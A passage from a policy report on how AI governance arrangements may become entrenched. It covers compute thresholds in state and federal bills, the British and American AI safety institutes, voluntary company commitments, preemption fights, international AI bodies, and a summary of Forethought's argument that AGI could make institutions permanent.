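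Lawmakers can also base thresholds on the company instead of the model. Revenue is easy to check, but a laboratory can raise billions from investors and sell nothing. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a 2026 post from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion with hardly any public presence. The FRONTIER bill avoids this loophole by applying its basic duties to anyone above the compute threshold, whatever their revenue. Its stricter tiers combine revenue with spending on AI development, starting at $50 million and $1 billion respectively over three years.

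A spending threshold will probably stay useful longer than a compute threshold. Inflation reduces the value of a fixed sum by a few per cent a year, and the leading companies are likely to keep spending heavily even if each model becomes cheaper to train. But a spending threshold wouldn't cover a small group that builds something dangerous on a modest budget. Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches and would cover companies that train models above 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development.

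### Who can move the number

No legislature or regulator seems to have changed the compute figure in any of these laws. The accompanying revenue and cost tests have changed more easily. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 had a revenue test of $100 million, according to a State Assembly analysis, and the final law raised it to $500 million. New York replaced its cost test with California's revenue test.

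The EU has the most flexible arrangement on paper. The Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by delegated act, as it can amend the list of high-risk uses. The AI Act requires it to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware efficiency when it does so.

California chose a weaker power. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed the Attorney General's authority to adjust which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, which the legislature can ignore. The law firm ZwillGen says one aim of the review is to keep the definitions in line with federal and international usage. The legislature also acknowledged in the law that smaller systems may become dangerous and that later legislation may need to consider more than compute.

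Federal bills would restrict changes to the threshold even more. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal under which the Secretary of Energy could suggest a new definition, but only a joint resolution of Congress could put it into effect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The same clause directs the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, the main reason to lower it. When the bill appeared, the Canary Institute was preparing comments suggesting that the sponsors let the official lower the threshold instead.

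A power to raise the threshold but not lower it makes sense if the main fear is that the law will gradually cover everyone. That fear was reasonable in 2023, when compute was growing quickly and lawmakers worried about burdening start-ups. The bill's separate revenue and spending tests now address much of it.

### Is 10²⁶ already frozen?

Few people have a strong reason to defend 10²⁶ as the threshold. No profession makes its living from it, as auditors do from certificates. Companies with models just below the threshold benefit from keeping it there, but since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵, even though McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

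The number is harder to change because other laws use it too. Three states now have it, and the FRONTIER bill would keep it even while displacing the state laws its sponsors list. None of these laws legally depends on another, so California could change its figure on its own. But developers would then face different definitions in different states, which New York's amendment avoided. Changing the number in all three states would require action by three legislatures and three governors, whereas in Europe the Commission can start the process alone.

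A legislature can easily add a rival test based on revenue, spending or capability without repealing the compute figure. A government can also leave the figure out. Crowell & Moring note that a 2026 U.S. executive order on voluntary oversight of frontier models set no compute figure and left the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

The 10²⁶ threshold has outlasted both the order that introduced it and the period in which no known model exceeded it. That looks like an early stage of freezing, though lawmakers may keep choosing it because no better measure is as easy to apply. California's first yearly recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If the department proposes a lower threshold and legislators reject it because New York and Illinois use 10²⁶, the case for freezing will be much stronger.

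## Safety institutes and voluntary commitments in the United States and Britain

Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a general law on the most capable AI models. Both governments rely on companies' promises and on small public bodies that test models with the developers' consent. A minister or a company can change most of these arrangements without a vote, so they should be less likely to freeze than the EU's rules. But both public bodies have outlasted the governments that created them.

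### Britain's institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million of initial funding. That November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the technology department and has no statute of its own. It had about 30 technical staff in spring 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. They tested models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and studied AI's effects on society. Developers gave them access to the models voluntarily.

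Labour won power in July 2024. In November, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said he would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers, but no such law has followed. In February 2025, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus.

The British institute and its main function, testing models for serious dangers, have therefore survived. Its work on society has partly given way to work on crime and security, which is a mild case of conversion. The institute doesn't seem short of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that its American counterpart has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies that the British institute receives roughly $80 million.

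### The American institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after the president's executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and was meant partly to carry out tasks that the order had given the department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

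President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office but left the institute open. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre became the companies' main contact in government for testing. Its job was to focus on threats to national security, examine foreign models and help protect American companies from burdensome rules abroad.

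In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre also stopped publishing its safety findings on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials will move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that the White House had already asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear politicians could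 alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

| | Britain, 2023–24 | Britain, 2026 | United States, 2023–24 | United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Technology department | Technology department | NIST | NIST, with informal reporting to the White House |
| Statute of its own | None | None | None | None |
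| Money | £100 million of initial funding | About $80 million a year | Up to $10 million for 2024 | $10 million a year |
| Main work | Testing models for serious dangers and studying effects on society | Testing models for serious dangers, with a focus on security and crime | Testing, guidelines and standards, including ways to label AI-made content | Testing for threats to national security, and standards |

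The 2025 renaming was a conversion. The events of 2026 look more like the start of a replacement, because the White House is taking over the centre's people and decisions while the centre formally stays where it was. The centre is not yet one of Gray's zombies, organisations that exist but achieve little. In October the data company Scale AI published a test of the risks AI poses in chemistry through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But the centre keeps its findings private, so outsiders have little way to judge how well it does its main job.

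Both bodies have survived a change of ruling party, one of the events that Lewis found most dangerous for American agencies. That is some evidence that they can last, although each has faced such a change only once.

### From the 2023 commitments to the Accord

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). They agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks and to invest in security. The journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the companies had not specified who would audit them or hold them to account.

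Eight more companies made the voluntary commitments in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the commitments "an important bridge to government action", and Biden signed his executive order seven weeks later. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and it also covered privacy, discrimination and jobs. By July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), agencies had finished every task due within 270 days, and Apple had become the sixteenth company to make the commitments. Trump revoked the order six months later, which ended the reporting requirement.

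According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the new administration dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks for months. Its attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. On 2 June Trump signed an order that led to a voluntary testing framework. The framework lets companies submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026).

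The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. All except xAI had also made the Biden commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

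The Accord set no dates for its four commitments. The companies agreed on dates with the administration in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

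The auditors have no deadline, and the administration has not explained how it will check that companies keep their promises. The Accord therefore fills only part of the gap O'Brien and Miller noticed in 2023. Companies now have to hire an auditor, but no one outside them has to act on what the auditor finds.

### What keeps coming back

Testing by agreement has now appeared under both presidents in the United States and both main parties in Britain. Company safety frameworks have too. In these documents, a developer sets out how it will detect and limit serious dangers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and California now requires large developers to do so. The Accord's internal standards closely resemble these frameworks.

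Other parts of the 2023 agenda have not returned. Biden's order tried to reduce discrimination by algorithms. Trump's order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), criticizes Colorado for banning such discrimination.

This recurrence may have a cause other than freezing. Companies own the models and employ most of the people who understand them, so every government has needed developers' cooperation to test models when no law compels access. This need is a constant cause in Stinchcombe's sense, and it would lead each administration to similar methods even if it knew nothing of its predecessor's. The return to testing after Mythos fits this explanation well.

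The earlier arrangements probably helped too. In 2026 the administration already had a centre with testing experience, and companies were used to working with it. If Congress gives officials the power to compel tests and they still test mainly by agreement, habit and existing relationships will be the more likely explanation.

### Easy to drop, easy to copy

Voluntary arrangements are the easiest kind to undo. A company that breaks a commitment faces embarrassment and perhaps a complaint that it misled its customers. Voluntary commitments can also lapse without anyone deciding to end them. The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues. Congress has passed no such rules, so the commitments still apply by their own terms, but the Accord has replaced them in public debate. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 commitments but have not signed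 the Accord.

The opposing argument is that promises matter because lawmakers copy them. The Biden White House said its executive order built on the commitments. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the Trump White House is considering making the Accord binding. Legislators who want a quick deal have good reason to start from terms the largest companies have already accepted.

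The order of events in 2026 suggests that copying also happens in the other direction. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, already included a requirement for outside audits by July, two months before the Accord. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would also need a licensed verifier with access to their records at any time. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

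Voluntary promises have not limited what lawmakers will consider, either. The same bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. Senate negotiators have drafted a similar power to block unsafe models, along with a general duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No company had volunteered for either in 2023. The promises seem to have influenced the less controversial parts of later bills, such as testing and disclosure, but little else.

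The Accord could gain more influence from its auditors than from its wording. Once six of the world's richest companies are paying for safety audits, the audit firms will have an interest in making audits compulsory. They will also depend on their clients, which may make them prefer lenient audits. The FRONTIER Act addresses this dependence by requiring a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence.

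### The contest over state law

While federal policy changed with each president, the states passed laws of their own, and Republicans in Washington tried to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were looking for another way to pass such a ban. They considered adding it to the yearly defence bill but dropped that plan, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

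Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. He also told agencies to consider withholding other grants unless states agreed not to enforce such laws, and asked two independent regulators to look for ways to override state law using their existing powers.

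One of them, the Federal Trade Commission, proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal law would displace a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. No court has settled the question. Colorado replaced its law before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, but businesses also opposed the law, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the change.

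Congress has considered narrower versions. In June Obernolte and Trahan published a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years but not laws on AI use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but harmful overall because it displaced so much state law. The FRONTIER Act, which is narrower still, would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave in place both general laws and rules for people who use AI.

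In November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace only weaker state laws. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that her party will control both chambers from January. But the president could veto any bill, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects this constraint to favour lighter rules. As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden any of the state laws.

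### Why override would shut out rivals

A state can try a new kind of AI rule if its legislature and governor agree. If the rule works, other states can copy it, and if it fails, as Colorado's did, the damage is limited to one state. Overriding state law would mean that alternatives could be tried only through Congress, where both chambers and usually the president must agree. This change resembles a move to a voting system in which a new party can no longer win a seat on its own.

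A single national rule would also deprive researchers of evidence that could justify changing it. If New York required audits and Texas relied on lawsuits, researchers could compare the results. Without such a comparison, they would have to guess how the alternatives would have worked, and the existing rule would be easier to defend.

The 2025 moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange for blocking state ones, so it would have preserved the absence of rules for ten years. The FRONTIER Act would replace the state rules with a federal one, and a three-year limit like the one in the June draft would reopen the question quickly.

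Supporters of a single standard reply that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups most. They can also point out that states have experimented less than this argument assumes, since New York rewrote its law to match California's. A federal minimum would keep some competition between states, because they could still set stricter rules. But it would work badly for state rules that are different rather than stricter. A court might struggle to decide whether a state law that made developers pay for any harm was "more protective" than a federal law that required audits.

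### What holds the institutes and the Accord in place

The table applies the five questions to the two institutes and the Accord.

| | British institute | American centre | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is organised to defend it? | Its own researchers and the technology department | OpenAI, which has lobbied for more funding, and members of both parties in Congress | The White House, and signatories that prefer it to binding law |
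| What have others built on it? | Developers' routines for testing before release | Testing agreements and partnerships such as Scale AI's | Very little until the audit contracts begin |
| How many must agree to change it? | The government alone | The administration alone | Any company can leave alone |
| How easily can a rival enter? | Fairly easily for private testers, who lack its links to the security services | Easily, since the White House is already taking over part of its role | Easily, through state laws or an act of Congress |
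| Does it rest on a moving quantity? | No | No | No |

The third row shows the main weakness of all three, though Congress may soon correct it for the American centre. In June a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

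If the bill passes, abolishing the centre will take another act of Congress, and agencies with that protection have closed about half as often as others. The law would do less to protect the centre's work, because a president could still leave the director's post empty or keep the test results private, as has already happened without the law.

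## International bodies for AI

Since August 2025, governments have created two UN bodies for AI and signed an agreement to found a separate organisation in Shanghai. None of the three can inspect a laboratory or fine a company. But because each belongs to many governments, no single minister can rename or close it, the way ministers in London and Washington can with their national AI institutes.

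### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The secretary-general recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them.

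The Panel publishes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and also publishes shorter briefs. It is not allowed to cover military AI. UN staff support it out of existing budgets, and governments, companies and foundations can add voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Panel first met in March and published its *Preliminary Report* in July. The report warns chiefly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and also that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on a risk is clear.

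In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke compares the AI Panel with the UN's climate panel. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries, and each round of assessments takes six or seven years. The AI Panel reports every year and was designed to work free of government influence. Developing countries wanted governments to have more say, but richer countries fiercely opposed this. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the AI Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

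This independence makes the Panel faster but may leave it with fewer defenders. A government that has approved a climate summary will find it awkward to dismiss the findings later. No government has approved the AI Panel's findings, so any government can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. The Panel presents its report there, and governments and others discuss it. Two co-chairs then write a summary, but the Dialogue cannot adopt rules.

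More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the European Journal of International Law's blog. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted to base AI governance on human rights law, but the statement by the main group of developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Access to AI technology was the most frequent theme, and *Dialogue as Governance* judges it the most likely subject for real commitments.

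The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task because its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a UN review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution has no provision for what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

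### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan. Eight more countries, among them Vietnam and Iran, signed within about two weeks.

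WAICO will deal only with civilian AI, according to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), who reviews the agreement article by article. It will match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help them build expertise, and coordinate their "governance rules and technical standards". Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

A Council of all WAICO's members will make its decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. Two-thirds of the members must attend. The Council tries to reach consensus first, and if it can't, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 could carry a decision if all 26 voted. Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles without negotiating another treaty, though nobody knows whether members would accept that.

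Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. WAICO can also earn money from projects and take donations from companies, individuals and other governments, if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort its aims.

The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026. Three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first of 38 founding members to do so, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Two more ratifications were still needed. Magliveras warns that if only three countries had ratified, two would be enough for a meeting, and a supposedly global organisation would work like a bilateral deal.

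### A treaty and a series of summits

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding treaty on AI. The treaty took roughly two years to negotiate and opened for signature in September 2024, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a report by the Berlin research institute GPPi. States that ratify it must ensure that public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They have more freedom in dealing with private companies and can exempt national security.

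The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by the organisation's members. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified it. The United States signed it under President Biden.

The AI summits have even less structure. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India held the next three. The series has no founding treaty, fixed membership or budget. Each host chooses the theme, and "safety" had disappeared from the title by the second summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025.

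The international scientific report on AI safety, commissioned by the Bletchley summit and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has lasted better than the summits' theme. When the UN Panel released its own report in 2026, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa wrote the accompanying message. Scientific assessment of AI now comes from both the summit report and the UN Panel, so it could continue if either one ended.

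| Body | What it can decide | Major states outside | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | The content of its own reports | None formally, but the US voted against its members | The Assembly may decide on its future in September 2027 |
| UN Dialogue | Nothing binding | None formally | Governments must agree on common understandings |
| WAICO | Its budget, its projects and possibly rules for members | US, India, Japan, Britain and the EU countries | Two more ratifications, as of 9 November 2026 |
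| Council of Europe convention | Its members can recommend how to interpret and apply it | China, India and Russia | Five ratifications |
| Summit series | Declarations that any country can refuse to sign | Varies | Nothing, as long as someone offers to host |

India has not joined WAICO, although it belongs to the BRICS group with China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns as a possible reason and warns that India could lose influence over AI rules by staying out.

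### One central body or several?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp set out this choice in 2020, before any of these bodies existed. They argued that a single body could carry more political weight and would spare governments the cost of following many forums, which small countries can least afford. But large organisations are often slow and brittle, and an agreement that every country is willing to join may require little of its members.

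They thought forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to agree, could help or harm. UN talks that required consensus failed to ban landmines in the 1990s, so campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated a ban elsewhere. In the 1980s, the United States and its allies moved intellectual property from a UN agency into trade talks, where they had more leverage over poorer countries. A single AI body would make both helpful and harmful forum shopping harder.

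Later writers disagree about whether to create a central body for AI. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog calls for a single treaty body, which it compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the technology. The post uses the name WAICO from China's proposal, but the agreement that countries signed does not include monitoring compliance among the body's functions. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, instead recommend strengthening existing institutions, because rivalry between states would hold back a new central one.

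Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in 2026 that binding cooperation is close to impossible for now. The United States has many of the leading companies and sees no reason to restrain them by treaty. China cannot accept outside inspectors who would need access to confidential models. Many other countries worry more about getting access to AI than about controlling it. The UN seeks consensus, so it tends to agree only on what the least willing government will accept.

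If that is right, governments cannot have a strong central body and are choosing between one weak body and several. The Dialogue could become the inadequate body that Cihon and colleagues feared, because governments have little reason to end a two-day meeting that costs little and threatens nobody, even if it achieves nothing. It would have trouble blocking anything better, though. The first Dialogue did not prevent the Shanghai signing, which took place nine days after it closed.

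### Do rival bodies keep the choice open?

New international AI bodies can still form. WAICO went from proposal to signature in under a year. Governments can also join as many bodies as they like, whereas a voter usually has to choose one party. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement. Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement a few months after its own AI law, which has an EU-style high-risk category, took effect. So the pool of potential members has not shrunk as the pool of available voters did in the 1920s.

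Technology could still lock countries into blocs. A health ministry might find a Chinese supplier through WAICO, train its staff on Chinese models and write Chinese technical standards into its contracts. Its government could leave WAICO with a year's notice, but replacing the systems would take far longer. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows standards in China, calls it an open question whether members will get real variety or end up adopting Chinese-led standards. Chatham House describes a coalition on the American side, Pax Silica, built around secure supply chains and economic advantage.

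If Mair's view of party systems applies here, the division between an American and a Chinese camp might freeze. Competition between two camps tends to be stable, so the division could outlast any of the organisations in it. But a lasting division would not by itself prove freezing, because the two countries' rivalry is a constant cause that would split AI bodies every year, regardless of what had been founded in 2026. Freezing would mean that countries stayed in their camps after the rivalry had eased, because changing suppliers and standards cost too much.

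For now, each body is easier to replace because there are several. That could change once members buy most of their AI through one camp, and the change would appear in contracts and technical standards before treaties.

### What holds these bodies in place

WAICO has the strongest defender, China, which proposed it, hosts it and has attached Xi's prestige to it. Support for the UN bodies is more scattered. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for AI work as donations shrink, which ought to make them keen defenders. But no agency's survival depends on the Panel, because governments declined to give its secretariat to the UN's digital technology office and preferred to draw on many agencies.

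So far, very little else depends on any of these bodies. The Panel and the Dialogue do depend on each other. The Panel's report is part of the Dialogue's programme and gives it a common starting point, while the Dialogue is the Panel's main audience.

The number of governments that must agree to a change varies widely between these bodies. The General Assembly can end or rewrite the Panel and the Dialogue with a new resolution. Bodies created by other international organisations have tended to end sooner than those founded by treaty. WAICO's Council can change its work by a two-thirds vote. The convention is the hardest to alter, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. A future party that disliked the text would probably find it easier to negotiate a new treaty with a few like-minded countries.

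None of these bodies depends on training compute or another quantity that changes with the technology, but their subject still changes. A panel that reports once a year could easily describe models that developers have already replaced, which is presumably why it may also publish briefs.

### If lasting rules come only after a crisis

Chatham House thinks rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and makes them harder to block. The institute looks at three past crises to see when a crisis produces lasting institutions.

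The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to lasting changes in international institutions. It hit all the major economies at once, regulators understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for managing the world economy. Governments also turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board. Both are still central almost twenty years later. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, and Chatham House argues that this helped entrench inequalities that persist today.

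The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 had a more limited effect on governance. It locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped it from spreading by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to such attacks, but hardly any international rules followed, because no international body had authority over the problem.

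Covid-19 was by far the deadliest of the three, with more than seven million recorded deaths, and Chatham House counts the response to it as a failure. Governments disputed where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate. Governments have since adopted a pandemic agreement, but important parts of it are missing or not binding.

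Chatham House concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, it harms all the major powers equally, people trust the experts involved, and a body able to coordinate the response already exists. This conclusion rests on only three cases, and the institute drew the conditions from the same crises they are meant to explain. The claim that international rules rarely come from foresight alone is also too broad. Governments founded the telegraph and postal unions in the nineteenth century because they wanted messages to cross borders, and no disaster forced them to. The claim is more convincing for rules that restrain powerful states and companies.

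Judged by these conditions, many possible AI crises would go badly. If an American or Chinese model caused the damage, the other country could blame its rival, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. The most likely exception is a failure that froze financial markets worldwide, because financial regulators already know how to work together.

The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 shows how much preparation can matter. By late September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries about an accident and one on helping them deal with it. They could move so fast because the IAEA had already finished guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Those guidelines were voluntary and had little effect before the accident.

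If AI follows this pattern, its critical juncture has not yet begun, and today's bodies matter mainly for what they will have ready when it does. The Panel could supply an agreed account of the risks, and national institutes could supply methods for testing models. Membership also matters, because if governments turned to WAICO after a crisis, the United States and the EU would start as non-members, much as poorer countries did in 2008.

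Britain's latest proposal may be most useful as preparation of this kind. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU. Of the bodies in the table, only the UN's two can count on all four taking part. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot pass laws, so any of the four could weaken the text or refuse to sign.

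Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so a delay in the G20 could delay that law too. The part on disclosing incidents is probably the most valuable, even if governments agree to it only as a voluntary guideline. The IAEA's guideline on reporting accidents was also voluntary until Chernobyl led governments to make it binding.

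## Whether advanced AI would make institutions harder to change

People run all the institutions described so far. They retire, change their minds and lose elections, and each of these events is a chance to change the institution. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove these chances, so that an institution founded this century could keep its aims for millions of years. Others think AI makes rules short-lived, because the technology changes faster than anyone can write or defend them.

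### How an institution could keep its aims

The most detailed case that advanced AI could make institutions permanent is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would make extremely stable institutions possible. It says much less about whether anyone would build them.

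The founders would first have to store their aims, which written texts do badly. The Bible, for example, records too little of its writers' thinking for anyone to find out what they would have thought about a new technology. With AGI, founders could store a mind instead, such as an AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with them. Computers can copy such a system exactly and repair damaged copies by comparing them. If each of three copies of a binary digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong in about one in 3,400 cases. With five copies, the majority will be wrong in about one in 100,000.

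The institution would then have to apply those aims to new situations. The aims of an AI system that keeps learning might change, as people's do. For important decisions, the institution could therefore reload the original system and give it only the information it needed. It could also give several copies the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. A very cautious institution could ban any research or philosophy that might lead it to question its aims.

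Finally, the institution would have to enforce its decisions. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, a strike or mutiny would no longer threaten the institution. It could even assign an AI system to watch each person. This step assumes that the institution already has no military or economic equal.

Finnveden and his co-authors compare these abilities with what has brought down governments in the past.

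| Cause of change | Example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power could defeat any group that gained from an invention |
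| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI systems would replace the soldiers |

Removing only one of these causes may not make an institution last much longer. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that an AI system's aims would never drift.

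### MacAskill's wider argument

William MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that change is impossible, whereas a society would be just as stuck if its rulers could change it but never wanted to. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that history could easily have avoided, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably make the future better or worse. Ordinary path dependence can keep a law in place for decades, which is far too short to meet the second condition.

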